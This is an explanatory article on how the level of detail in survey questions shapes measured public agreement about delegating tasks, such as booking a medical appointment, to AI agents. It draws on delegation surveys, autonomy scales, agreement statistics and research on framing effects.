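# How the level of detail in task descriptions affects measured public agreement on delegating to AI

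## What delegation, granularity and agreement mean

Delegation means letting an artificial intelligence (AI) system carry out some or all of a task, with or without human approval. Pollsters, academics and AI companies regularly ask the public which tasks they would delegate, such as drafting a letter, reading a scan or paying a bill. They tend to report the answers as agreement or disagreement, and other people use those answers to make decisions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes uses for AI developers shaping how their models behave, policymakers drafting regulation and researchers tracking the technology's effects.

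The designers of a survey must choose its granularity, meaning how much detail they use to describe a task. They can ask about arranging a medical appointment as a whole, or about each step. Can the same public appear divided about the whole task but united about most of its steps?

Americans judged the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which reshaped US health insurance, differently from many of its individual provisions. In the *Kaiser November Health Tracking Poll*, which the health research organisation KFF ran in the law's early years, 37 percent viewed the law favourably and 44 percent unfavourably, yet majorities liked many of its elements. Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser Poll* reports that about 84 percent favoured making insurers provide easily understood benefit summaries, and 80 percent favoured tax credits for small businesses. On the individual mandate, the requirement to obtain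 insurance, 63 percent were unfavourable. Opinion on each of these provisions was more one-sided than opinion on the law as a whole.

Part of the reason is that people judging the whole Affordable Care Act were not necessarily thinking of its parts. In November 2016, KFF found that 79 percent of Clinton voters and 15 percent of Trump voters viewed the law favourably, while majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents favoured letting young adults stay on their parents' insurance. KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024) reports that two-thirds of adults thought it very important to keep the ban on refusing coverage because of a person's medical history, but only 39 percent knew that the ban was part of the Act. Opinion of the whole law also changed over time, and by early 2026, 58 percent viewed it favourably.

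The analogy with AI is limited because Congress passed the Act as a package, whereas a patient can let an AI system do only some parts of a task. Answers about individual parts are therefore more useful for delegation than they were for the Act, provided a real system could perform those parts separately.

### A specialist appointment in five parts

In this example, an AI agent (software that can plan and carry out several steps on its own) has to arrange a specialist medical appointment. Pollsters ask the public about the whole task, then about five of its parts. The figures in this table are invented.

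| What respondents judge | Invented support |
|---|---|
| Arrange the appointment (whole task) | 50% |
| Find clinics | 90% |
| Compare times | 85% |
| Summarise symptoms | 75% |
| Choose the clinic | 35% |
| Confirm and pay without asking | 15% |

Suppose also that everyone answers yes or no, and that the pollsters count it as agreement when at least 70 percent of respondents give the same answer. The public then splits evenly on the whole task but agrees on four of its five parts, all except whether the agent should choose the clinic. Large majorities want the agent to find clinics, compare times and summarise symptoms, and 85 percent do not want it to pay without asking.

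Half of the respondents accept the whole task but only 15 percent accept the agent paying without asking, so at least 35 percent said yes to the first and no to the second. Those two answers can be consistent, because "Arrange the appointment" doesn't specify whether the agent checks with the patient before paying, and many of these respondents may have pictured an agent that does.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 everyday scenarios. One was appointment scheduling, described in a single line as coordinating with providers to schedule appointments. When respondents were asked how the AI should do it, about 77 percent of the usable answers called for the AI to perform the task or act on the person's behalf. One respondent wanted it to find and coordinate times but to "ask for my approval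 before confirming any appointment". The one-line description had left open whether the AI would need that approval. The percentage is rough because each scenario drew fewer than 60 respondents on average, and it covers only people who already wanted some AI involvement.

### Three changes that all pass for "finer"

Asking about appointments "in finer detail" could mean any of three things, and these can change people's answers for different reasons.

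Splitting a task replaces one question about the whole with separate questions about its parts. A patient who rejects the agent entirely for fear of an unwanted charge can now object only to the payment, and support for finding clinics rises even though the patient hasn't changed their mind. The separate questions also leave out the risk of one agent holding a person's symptoms, diary and bank card all at once, so agreement to each part is not agreement to a system that does them all.

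Adding detail keeps the single question but fills in the context, the stakes or the safeguards. The pollster might specify a routine skin check, a fee of no more than $200 and free cancellation for a day. If respondents disagreed because they were imagining different appointments, their disagreement should shrink once they have the same one in mind. It could also grow, since mentioning the fee will alarm some people who had not thought about money. A safeguard such as free cancellation clarifies the proposal but also improves it, so higher support afterwards may only mean that people prefer the better offer.

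The remaining change is from a general rule to a particular case. People judging the rule "AI agents may book medical appointments for patients" have to consider everyone it would cover, including the confused, the very ill and those whose agent makes a mistake. The question of whether an agent should book next Tuesday's opening for one man with a sore knee comes with specific facts, and the answer matters little to anyone else. A person can support the rule but object to this booking, or see no harm in the booking but oppose the rule. Cases also do not combine into a rule the way steps combine into a task, unless someone first decides which cases are typical.

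Dreksler and colleagues used a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. They found that most of the public-opinion questions were about AI in general, followed by questions about applications in a particular domain. They also found that support can vary widely with the domain, task or application, so it is risky to infer people's views on booking agents from their views on AI. They caution that someone who supports a use of AI does not necessarily intend to use it, so the same person may answer differently when asked whether a use should be allowed and whether they would want it for themselves.

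Survey designers often make several of these changes together. Changing "Should AI have a role in healthcare?" to "Should an agent compare clinic times for you, if you approve the booking?" narrows the task, adds a safeguard and asks about the respondent personally. If support rises, researchers cannot tell which change caused it.

### How much work, and who signs off

Delegation is a matter of degree, and engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed the public using four steps: the human works alone, the human leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and the human assists, or the AI works alone. They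 collected roughly ten responses on each of 100 tasks, half from people who imagined doing the task themselves and half from people who imagined asking someone else to do it. The most common answer was that the human should lead with AI help, and the average answer did not reach full automation for any task. Those preferences predate today's agents, but the four steps are still useful for describing the range of delegation.

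A yes-or-no question has to divide this range at some point. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of each task people would want an AI to do if it were able to do the whole task. Across all their scenarios, 16 percent of answers were "none" and 15 percent were "the entire amount". A journalist could accurately report that 84 percent of answers favoured some delegation, that 41 percent favoured a lot or all of it, or that 15 percent favoured all of it.

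How much of a task an agent does is separate from whether it needs approval before the final step. An agent might find the clinics, compare times, summarise the symptoms, pick a clinic and fill in the payment form, but still have no final say because it must wait for the patient to press a button. Another agent might only pay for a booking that the patient made. This is a small part of the work, but if the agent pays without asking first, it has the authority to spend money.

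Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy by its user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that developers can choose this role regardless of how capable the agent is. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The user is an approver at the fourth of their five levels, and is needed only when the agent gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, also use five levels but place required sign-off at the third. Readers therefore need to know which scale is being used to understand what "level 3" or "level 4" implies about approval.

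Choudhuri and colleagues draw the distinction most sharply. They call the point at which AI begins to produce the work the action boundary, and the point at which a person's sign-off becomes optional the decision-making boundary. They surveyed 448 software developers at Microsoft and classified 1,535 of their written responses by the most autonomy each would tolerate. In 74 percent of these responses, the developer would accept, at most, AI work that needs approval. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work, while those who identified with a task were less likely to make sign-off optional. This difference is only suggestive evidence that people treat the two as separate decisions, since the margins of error around the estimates for the two boundaries overlap considerably and all the respondents worked for one company.

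Evidence from everyday tasks points the same way. Wheeler and colleagues found that, after controlling for other factors, how much collaboration people thought a task required was unrelated to how much of it they wanted automated. They propose measuring four things separately: how much the AI executes, how much the human takes part, who leads, and who holds authority over consequential actions. They also report that respondents often wanted to keep the final say, but only 8.8 percent of the written answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a similar power. Respondents had to raise the point themselves, so the share who want approval is probably higher, but the study cannot show how much higher.

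Approval is also a weaker safeguard in some systems than in others. Feng and colleagues worry about users who stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent proposes. They argue that when one careless tap can release an action, the risk is much the same as with an agent that never asks for approval.

### Three ways to express agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of respondents on one side of a question. Whoever reports it chooses a consensus threshold, the share above which they will call the result agreement. In the invented appointment figures, four parts reach agreement at a threshold of 70 percent, but only three do at 80 percent because the symptom summary drops out. The measure is easy to explain and shows which way people lean, but it describes one question at a time and does not show whether people view tasks differently.

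Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement across many tasks by comparing how much people differ when they rate the same task with how much they would differ if all the answers were shuffled randomly among the tasks. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than the shuffle would produce. Lubars and Tan obtained 0.063 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.174 when they imagined asking someone else to do it, both very low. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most contentious tasks. The same respondents seldom chose full automation for any task, so the survey shows both a shared general preference for human leadership and little agreement on which tasks deserve more AI than others.

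Some reported alphas measure agreement among raters other than the public. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports alphas of 0.539 and 0.511 for AI experts' judgments of what current systems can do and how much human involvement the work needs. The team arranged extra reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together, which probably raised the figures. The alpha of 0.93 in the paper by Choudhuri and colleagues is even less related to public opinion, because it measures how closely two researchers and a panel of AI models agreed when classifying the developers' comments.

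Intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in answers that lies between tasks. It is 1 if everyone gives each task the same rating and the tasks differ, and 0 if knowing the task doesn't help predict the answer. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers how much they wanted AI to take over tasks from their own occupations. Across 844 tasks, the intraclass correlation was 0.050 after adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, so about 5 percent of the remaining variation lay between tasks. The other 95 percent was within-task disagreement, the spread of answers that different people give about the same task, mixed with any inconsistency in each person's own ratings. The correlation was 0.405 in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had selected those tasks partly because workers agreed about them and partly because their average ratings stood out, so a higher value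 was almost guaranteed.

Some of that spread comes from lasting differences between people. In Choudhuri and colleagues' statistical model of developers' answers, the type of work, the developers' feelings about it and their measured traits together explained about 7 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they would accept. Allowing each developer a general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised the figure to 49 percent. A better task description is unlikely to remove such differences.

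## Choosing how finely to describe a task

A pollster interested in AI and medical appointments could ask about healthcare administration, booking an appointment, or pressing the button that confirms one. Each is a reasonable unit, but the choice limits which disagreements respondents can express. Labour statisticians, industrial psychologists and engineers have been dividing tasks into parts for decades, so survey designers can use an existing method. These methods suit different purposes and can divide the same task into quite different parts.

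### Using an occupational database

The US Department of Labor publishes O*NET, a database of US occupations. It groups occupations into sectors and lists the tasks each involves, such as "Schedule appointments with clients" for tax preparers. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 923 occupations and 18,796 task statements, or about 20 per occupation. O*NET also groups tasks from different occupations by kind of activity. The broadest groups, called generalized work activities, have names like "Scheduling Work and Activities".

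A pollster who takes a description from O*NET cannot easily be accused of wording it to get a particular answer. Other researchers can ask about the same description later, and O*NET includes duties that a research team might not think of.

However, O*NET describes paid work, so it covers a receptionist booking appointments but not a patient calling to make one. Its statements also vary in breadth. One statement for accountants covers preparing, examining or analysing several kinds of financial record. An accountant might welcome AI that examines records but not AI that prepares them. Ranjit and colleagues acknowledge that readers can interpret the statements differently. They kept only the 171 tasks that at least three of their workers knew very well.

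Researchers who use a published list still have to decide what to include. Shao and colleagues used the AI model GPT-4o to select occupations and tasks that people could do on a computer. They also removed rare tasks and those with incomplete records, which left 2,131 tasks. Ranjit and colleagues used GPT-4o similarly, but it excluded some occupations that researchers widely regard as exposed to AI, including nursing and teaching, so they added those back by hand.

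### Dividing until failure is tolerable

The psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan set out hierarchical task analysis in *Task Analysis and Training Design* (1967), to help employers work out what trainees needed to learn. The analyst starts with a goal, lists the sub-goals that lead to it, and writes a plan giving their order and conditions. The analyst can then divide each sub-goal in the same way, so the method needs a rule for when to stop.

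Annett and Duncan's rule is to multiply the probability of failing at a sub-goal by the cost of failing, and to stop dividing the sub-goal when the product is acceptably small. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of overlooking a suitable clinic, which would waste $5 worth of the patient's time, and a 3 percent chance of wrongly paying a $200 fee. The expected costs are 50 cents and $6. An analyst who tolerates an expected cost of up to $1 would leave "find clinics" whole but divide "pay the fee" into checking the amount, reading the refund terms and authorising the charge.

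This puts the detail where mistakes matter and spares respondents a dozen questions about searching a directory. The plan is also useful because a list of parts doesn't show whether the agent checks with the patient between them.

A survey analyst has to decide how bad a failure would be before asking the public anything, which is difficult because an unexpected $200 charge is a nuisance for some patients and means missed rent for others. Multiplying the chance of a loss by its size also treats a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10,000 as equal to a one-in-ten chance of losing $10, since both come to $1, and many people would not see them that way. A pollster could reduce the problem by asking a small pilot group what could go wrong and how bad it would be, then using their answers to decide where to divide the task.

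The method also suits tasks with an obvious sequence of sub-goals, such as booking an appointment, better than tasks without one, such as comforting a distressed friend. In their review of earlier research, Ranjit and colleagues report that AI is more likely to affect tasks that people can break into explicit steps and check against clear rules. A survey limited to tasks that divide easily into steps may therefore over-represent the tasks that suit AI best, and make the public look keener on delegation than it is.

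### Dividing by function

Engineers often divide a task by the kind of work each part involves. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguish four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. An agent might gather and analyse information on its own, suggest a decision, and leave the action to a person.

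The same four functions apply to booking a clinic, trading shares or sorting job applications, so a pollster can compare answers across different tasks. They also correspond to choices developers can make when building a system. But as Lubars and Tan point out, Parasuraman and his co-authors were mainly concerned with performance, including reliability and cost. People may care about differences that matter little to performance.

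Lubars and Tan's own survey includes a small test of this. They asked about three medical jobs for three illnesses. The jobs roughly follow the functions (diagnosing, planning treatment, and explaining both to the patient). Respondents imagined asking a qualified person to do the job. Scores run from 1 (human alone) to 4 (AI alone).

| | Flu | Depression | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
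| Planning treatment | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Explaining to the patient | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The average score across illnesses falls from 2.2 for diagnosing to 1.7 for explaining, and the average across functions falls from 2.3 for flu to 1.7 for cancer. The illness therefore made at least as much difference as the function, and a pollster who divided medicine only by function would have missed this. The evidence is weak, though, because each score comes from about five people. If one person had moved one step along the scale, the score would have changed by 0.2.

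### Dividing by consequence

A pollster can also separate steps that a person could undo from those that are final. For example, a patient can delete a message that an agent has drafted, but cannot take it back once the agent has sent it and the clinic has read it.

Some people make this division without being asked to. In the written answers that Wheeler and colleagues collected, one respondent wanted an AI that adjusts a person's health routine to work "autonomously" but wanted "to approve and review major changes". Another was happy for an agent to cancel a subscription without asking, but wanted proof of the cancellation afterwards. Across all the tasks, 66 percent of usable answers asked for help or collaboration, 48 percent asked the AI to do the work or act for the person, and 26 percent asked for both. Making people choose between an assistant and an autonomous agent would have misrepresented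 that last group.

Dividing a task by consequence separates its reversible steps from its final ones, and the point between them is a natural place for a system to stop and ask for approval. This division also produces few parts, which keeps the survey short.

However, a reversible step can become final. A booking can be undone only until the clinic's deadline for free cancellation, so the pollster has to state the terms. People may also object to a step for reasons other than finality. In the invented figures for the appointment, only 35 percent of respondents want the agent to choose the clinic, even though the patient could change that choice at any time before booking. A pollster who divided the task by consequence would group this step with harmless ones like comparing times and miss the objection to it.

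### One appointment, two sets of parts

The result for the specialist appointment depends heavily on which of these last two methods is used. In this version of the example, the clinic allows free cancellation for a day but does not refund its fee.

| Step | By function | By consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Search public listings for clinics | Gathering | Reversible |
| Describe the symptoms to a clinic to ask if it treats them | Gathering | Final |
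| Compare openings with the patient's diary | Analysing | Reversible |
| Choose a clinic and time | Deciding | Reversible |
| Book a slot with free cancellation | Acting | Reversible |
| Pay a non-refundable fee | Acting | Final |

Dividing the task by function gives four parts, two of which, gathering information and acting, mix reversible steps with irreversible ones. A respondent who would let the agent book a slot but not spend money has no good answer to "Should the agent act on your behalf?" A respondent worried about medical privacy has the same trouble with a question about gathering information, which sounds harmless but includes telling a stranger about the symptoms.

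Dividing the task into steps that can be undone and steps that cannot solves both of those problems but creates another. The second group includes both disclosing symptoms and paying a fee, which people may oppose for different reasons. If 60 percent reject delegating "steps that cannot be undone", the pollster cannot tell whether they want to protect their privacy or their money.

Using both divisions at once separates all six steps but requires six questions instead of four or two. This is manageable for one task but not for fifty, so the pollster has to choose a division based on what the answers are for. A developer deciding where an agent should ask for approval mostly needs the division by consequence. A hospital deciding which software to buy may learn more from the division by function, since products tend to specialise in searching, summarising or booking.

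Whatever method they use, pollsters should decide how to divide the task before they see any answers, because splitting some parts more finely can change the apparent amount of agreement. With the original five parts and a consensus threshold of 70 percent, the invented public agreed on four parts out of five, or 80 percent. If a pollster replaced "find clinics" with four equally uncontroversial steps, such as checking the distance and checking the opening hours, the public would agree on seven parts out of eight, or 88 percent, even though nobody had changed their mind.

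### What surveys about AI have chosen

Most of the available surveys use short descriptions of whole tasks, but the researchers arrived at those tasks in different ways.

To get a varied set of tasks, Lubars and Tan collected 389 candidates from AI conference papers, descriptions of occupations, media coverage and daily life, then cut them to 100 while keeping at least seven in each of eight categories, such as health and art. The resulting tasks vary widely in size. They include telling a joke and brushing your teeth, but also overseeing the construction of a building, which involves months of work by many people.

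The researchers' two alphas, 0.063 and 0.174, might be so low partly because some tasks were broader than others. People who picture different parts of a construction project could give different answers. But breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because breaking up with a partner, which is a single conversation, was as contentious as the much broader task of cleaning the house. Each respondent also rated only one task, so the researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether someone who rejected AI for that task would have rejected it for everything.

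Shao and colleagues thought harder about the level of detail and chose O*NET task statements, which lie between whole occupations and low-level activities. One statement, for marketing managers, is about compiling lists that describe their products or services. They decided against whole occupations because the tasks within an occupation vary a great deal, and against low-level activities, such as "translate information", because these are too far removed from the actual responsibilities of a job and from the longer workflows that AI agents are likely to take on. The 1,500 workers rated only tasks from their own occupations that they had done before, so they were less likely than the general public to misunderstand a short description.

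This is a sensible choice for studying jobs, but it makes approval harder to measure. Shao and colleagues describe their tasks as complex and multi-step, and one example combines analysing a borrower's finances with judging the risk of lending. A credit analyst who would hand the analysis to AI but keep the judgement has to give a single number for both.

Wheeler and colleagues tried to keep the level of detail constant by writing all 45 descriptions with a similar length, tone and amount of information. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of the activity that showed neither a person nor an AI. This makes it less likely that one task scored higher than another because its description was more inviting. It also means that the survey cannot be used to estimate how more or less detail would have affected the scores.

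Descriptions of equal length can cover very different amounts of work. The scenario on translation describes one activity. The scenario on job applications, which is about as long, covers searching for jobs, filling out forms and preparing for interviews. Someone who wants help finding vacancies but intends to prepare for interviews without help might answer "a moderate amount", and so might someone who wants a little help with everything. To keep tasks similar in breadth, a survey designer could count the separate actions or decisions each task involves instead of the words in its description.

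### A favourable average can hide a divided task

Shao and colleagues report that workers were positive about automating 46.1 percent of the 844 tasks, meaning that each of these tasks had an average rating above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 stands for wanting AI to do the task "moderately". A task can meet this threshold even when workers disagree about it, so the figure does not show agreement on nearly half of all tasks. For example, if five workers answer 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the average is 3.4 and the task counts as positive, although two of the five want little or no automation.

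The variance figures suggest that such splits were common. The estimated variance was 0.066 between tasks and 1.254 within them, so 5 percent of the variation lay between tasks. The square roots of these variances mean that tasks typically differed from the overall average by about a quarter of a point, while individual ratings typically differed from their task's average by more than a full point.

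The model included an adjustment for each task but none for each worker, although workers usually rated several tasks. The variation within tasks therefore partly reflects some workers' tendency to rate everything high or low. Some of this variation might disappear if the same workers rated every task, but that survey would be hard to run because few people have experience in jobs as different as tax preparation and petroleum engineering.

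The small number of ratings per task adds further uncertainty. The researchers collected 7,016 ratings before excluding some participants, so the 844 tasks received at most about eight each on average. With eight ratings and this much disagreement, a task's average would typically be off by about 0.4 points because of who happened to answer, which is more than the quarter of a point by which tasks really tended to differ. The top-ranked task, scheduling appointments with clients for tax preparers, scored a perfect 5.00, but the data include only ten tax preparers. The ranking of individual tasks is therefore much less reliable than the general finding that workers disagreed.

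The higher intraclass correlation of 0.405 comes from the 238 tasks that the researchers selected partly because workers agreed about them, so it cannot count as evidence of agreement. As an extreme example, suppose four workers flip a coin for each of 844 tasks and report heads as yes and tails as no. All four coins will match for about one task in eight, or roughly 105 tasks. If a researcher keeps only those tasks, all of the variation lies between tasks, and the workers seem to agree perfectly. The real ratings were not coin flips, but selecting tasks this way would also inflate their measured agreement. A fair test would select the tasks using half of the workers and measure agreement among the other half.

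The researchers used the subset differently and more reasonably, to check whether noisy ratings had distorted their results. They had sorted tasks into four groups by whether workers wanted automation and whether AI could provide it. The share of tasks that met both conditions was 41.6 percent in the subset and 43.1 percent overall, so the general result was similar.

### Combining tasks into broader categories

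Researchers often collect answers about specific tasks and then report them by category. Wheeler and colleagues showed each respondent one scenario from each of nine areas of life. They thought each scenario had too few ratings to compare individual tasks, so they compared the areas.

On a scale from 0 for no automation to 4 for automating the entire task, travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37, learning 2.26, household management 2.09 and personal finance 2.07. Workplace tasks, physical health and creative work averaged between 1.93 and 1.96. Most areas were close together, with mental health the clearest exception at 1.51.

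The averages hide wide variation in the answers. In personal finance, 17.0 percent of answers called for automating the entire task and 18.7 percent for automating none of it. The area covers both cancelling unused subscriptions and bringing together information from all of a person's bank accounts. People might disagree with each other about delegating financial tasks, or the same person might react differently to these two tasks. The published averages cannot separate the two explanations.

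Workers' comments in the survey by Shao and colleagues show a similar problem. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks had a positive average. One worker from the sector wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious, but with "No content creation". The sector-wide figure cannot reflect this distinction between functions, so it looks like a general rejection of AI.

The choice of formula also matters. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) asked whether benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, reward abilities that workers want AI to have. They took the ratings that Shao and colleagues had collected and grouped the tasks into 24 of O*NET's generalized work activities, leaving out three that had fewer than five rated tasks. They scored each activity by the share of its tasks with an average rating of at least 3.5.

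Suppose workers' ratings average 3.6, 3.6 and 1.5 for the three tasks in one activity, and 3.4 for each of the three tasks in another. The first activity ranks higher by the share of tasks averaging above 3.5 (67 percent versus zero), but the second ranks higher by average rating (3.4 versus 2.9). The same answers can therefore produce opposite rankings, depending on the formula.

When Haupt and colleagues replaced their threshold with averages, the ranking of benchmark questions by workers' desire for automation changed noticeably. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranking by how much human involvement workers wanted changed less, with a correlation of 0.90. A threshold-based score of 67 percent for an activity means that two-thirds of its tasks passed the threshold, not that two-thirds of workers want AI to do them.

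Grouping tasks can make strong, opposing views look like near indifference. Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments with clients the maximum rating of 5.00, while ticket agents gave 1.67 to contacting customers about travel changes or to confirm reservations. Both tasks involve telling customers when to turn up, and someone who put them in the same category would get an average of about 3.3, a mild preference that neither group of workers expressed.

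### When economists changed the unit

Economists studying automation had already found that the unit of analysis can greatly affect estimates of risk. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how likely each of 702 occupations was to be automated and concluded that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used survey data on what individual workers did in their jobs and put the US figure at 9 percent.

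The main reason they gave was that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne assigned one risk to everyone in an occupation, so if they judged bookkeeping automatable, every bookkeeper counted as at risk. Arntz and her colleagues allowed for many bookkeepers also advising clients or working with colleagues, which is harder to automate.

These estimates concern what machines could do, rather than what people want them to do. Arntz and her colleagues also used different data and a different statistical method, so the estimates differ in more than the unit of description. But they show how describing work by occupation can hide variation that describing it by task reveals. They also directly influenced later surveys. Lubars and Tan, for example, took some of their 100 tasks from Frey and Osborne's occupations, choosing ones that ranged from low to high risk.

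Dividing jobs into finer units does not always make the effects of AI look smaller, because the proportion of workers affected depends heavily on how much of a job has to change before it counts. Shao and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of around 80 percent of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of 19 percent. Similarly, someone has to decide how many parts of the appointment an agent must handle before saying that the public has delegated it.

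### Why comparing these surveys cannot settle the question

Ordering the surveys from broad task descriptions to narrow ones might seem to show whether agreement increases with detail. Scheduling looks like a convenient test because all three main surveys asked about it.

| Description of the task | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an important business meeting with several coworkers | About five online workers, in or before 2019 | Who should do the work, from 1 (human only) to 4 (AI only) | Average of 3.0 |
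| Schedule appointments with clients | At most ten tax preparers, in 2025 | How much they want AI to do it, from 1 to 5 | Average of 5.0 |
| Coordinating with providers to schedule appointments | Dozens of adults with experience of AI, in 2026 | How the AI should do it, in their own words | About 77% wanted it to act for them |

Scheduling was fairly popular each time, but the differences between the results have too many possible causes to single one out. A business meeting may feel riskier than an appointment with a client. Tax preparers may be unusually tired of scheduling. The 2019 respondents had never used anything like a current AI agent, whereas more than half of the 2026 respondents used language models daily. The scales also measured different things, since someone can want AI to do most of a task and still want a human to lead it.

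Lost baggage shows how much the choice of respondents alone could matter. Ticket agents rated tracing lost bags at 1.50, joint lowest of the 844 tasks in the survey by Shao and colleagues. In the study by Wheeler and colleagues, people most wanted automation in travel, which included following up on a lost bag. The study reports no separate average for baggage, so the contrast is only suggestive. But a traveller waiting for a suitcase and an employee paid to find it have different interests, however finely the task is described.

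The measures of agreement are also hard to compare. Lubars and Tan's lower alpha of 0.063 is similar to the 0.050 that Shao and colleagues found for the share of variation between tasks, but this doesn't show that the more carefully chosen O*NET tasks had no effect on agreement. Lubars and Tan used a four-point scale and asked each person about one task. Shao and colleagues used a five-point scale, asked most people about several tasks and adjusted for their backgrounds. Either survey might have produced a different figure with the other's methods. To find out how granularity affects agreement, researchers would have to randomly give similar people broad or detailed descriptions of the same tasks and keep the scale the same.

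## How the description changes people's answers

For decades, psychologists have given randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same thing and compared their answers. Political scientists have compared people's views of a principle with their views of its applications. This research shows several ways a description can change an answer, but most of it concerns illnesses, charities or civil liberties rather than AI, so applying it to the specialist appointment takes some guesswork.

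### People picture different things

In 2025, the polling company Ipsos found that 42 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 41 percent thought the reverse. The same year, the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent were concerned about AI and 10 percent were excited. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by the polling firm Second Raven, compares the two polls and then reports the firm's own study of what respondents have in mind.

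On 30 October 2025, the firm asked 500 American adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT, but others had pictured search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some something futuristic.

Overall, 50 percent agreed with the statement and 20 percent disagreed. Among people who had considered only the effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed. The other 36 percent of respondents had considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses. In that group, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

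Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. This goes too far, because the interviews came after the answers. People who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify their view, and nobody randomly assigned them to think about society. The firm's result of 50 to 20 is also far from the 42 to 41 that Ipsos got with the same statement, so something besides the wording must matter.

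The closest academic counterpart is an experiment by Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon, in *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*. They collected words related to AI in a study of 705 people, then tested on 552 people whether the choice of term affected how anxious they felt. It did, and people reacted more positively to "computers" than to "robots" or "new technologies". The experiment measured anxiety rather than willingness to delegate, but it supports the idea that people respond to whatever a term brings to mind.

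A poll question that leaves out details could make the public look divided about delegating a task when most people agree. Suppose 90 percent of the public would accept an agent that asks before paying, and 15 percent would accept one that pays without asking. The question doesn't say which agent it means, so half of the respondents picture the first and half picture the second. If what people picture is unrelated to their views, about 53 percent will say yes. The poll shows an almost even split, even though 90 percent would accept the first agent and 85 percent wouldn't accept the second.

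A vague description can also produce false agreement. Suppose half of the public wants an agent that only lists clinics, the other half wants one that handles everything, and each half would reject the other's choice. If everyone pictures the agent they want, everyone will support "AI help with appointments". Support will fall to 50 percent once the pollster says which agent is on offer.

Adding detail would correct both results, raising agreement in the first example and reducing it in the second. A pollster can find out which to expect by asking a small pilot group to describe the agent they have in mind. This is especially useful for a new technology, since some respondents will use it every day and others will know it only from the news.

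### Naming what a question leaves out

The unpacking effect is a change in judgement when a question names the components of something instead of leaving them implicit. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around it in *Support Theory* (1994). In one experiment, people estimated a 58 percent chance that a death in the United States was from a natural cause. Other people separately estimated the chances for cancer, heart problems and all other natural causes, which together cover the same deaths, and these estimates added up to 73 percent.

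Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people judge how likely a possibility is by how much evidence for it comes to mind, which they call its support. When people compare two possibilities, the judged probability of one is its support divided by the total support for both. For example, suppose a patient's support is 2 for "the agent makes a mistake" and 8 for "everything goes well." The patient would judge the chance of a mistake to be 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20 percent. If the pollster then mentions double bookings and unexpected charges, which the patient had forgotten, the support for a mistake might double to 4. The judged chance would rise to 4 ÷ (4 + 8), or 33 percent, although the agent's reliability hasn't changed.

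Doctors also gave a higher total probability to the same set of diagnoses when more of them were named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors and asked how likely various diagnoses were. One group considered gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. The other group's list also named appendicitis and two more conditions. Those three and "none of the above" together received 69 percent, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 percent with the shorter list and 16 percent with the longer one.

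The same researchers showed that naming possibilities can change what people decide to do. They told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. They named only sinusitis as an example for half the students, and added four dangerous conditions in or around the brain for the other half. Twenty percent of the first group recommended a head scan, compared with 32 percent of the second. This is the closest of their results to a survey about delegation, because the students recommended an action rather than estimated a probability.

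Another of the experiments suggests that people don't just overestimate whatever a question asks about. Half of a group of 149 students estimated a heart patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay, and the other half estimated his chance of dying. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to almost 100. When 52 doctors each judged one of four possible outcomes for the same patient, the averages added up to 164 percent. The alternative to surviving is obvious, but each doctor was given only one outcome and had to think of the other three.

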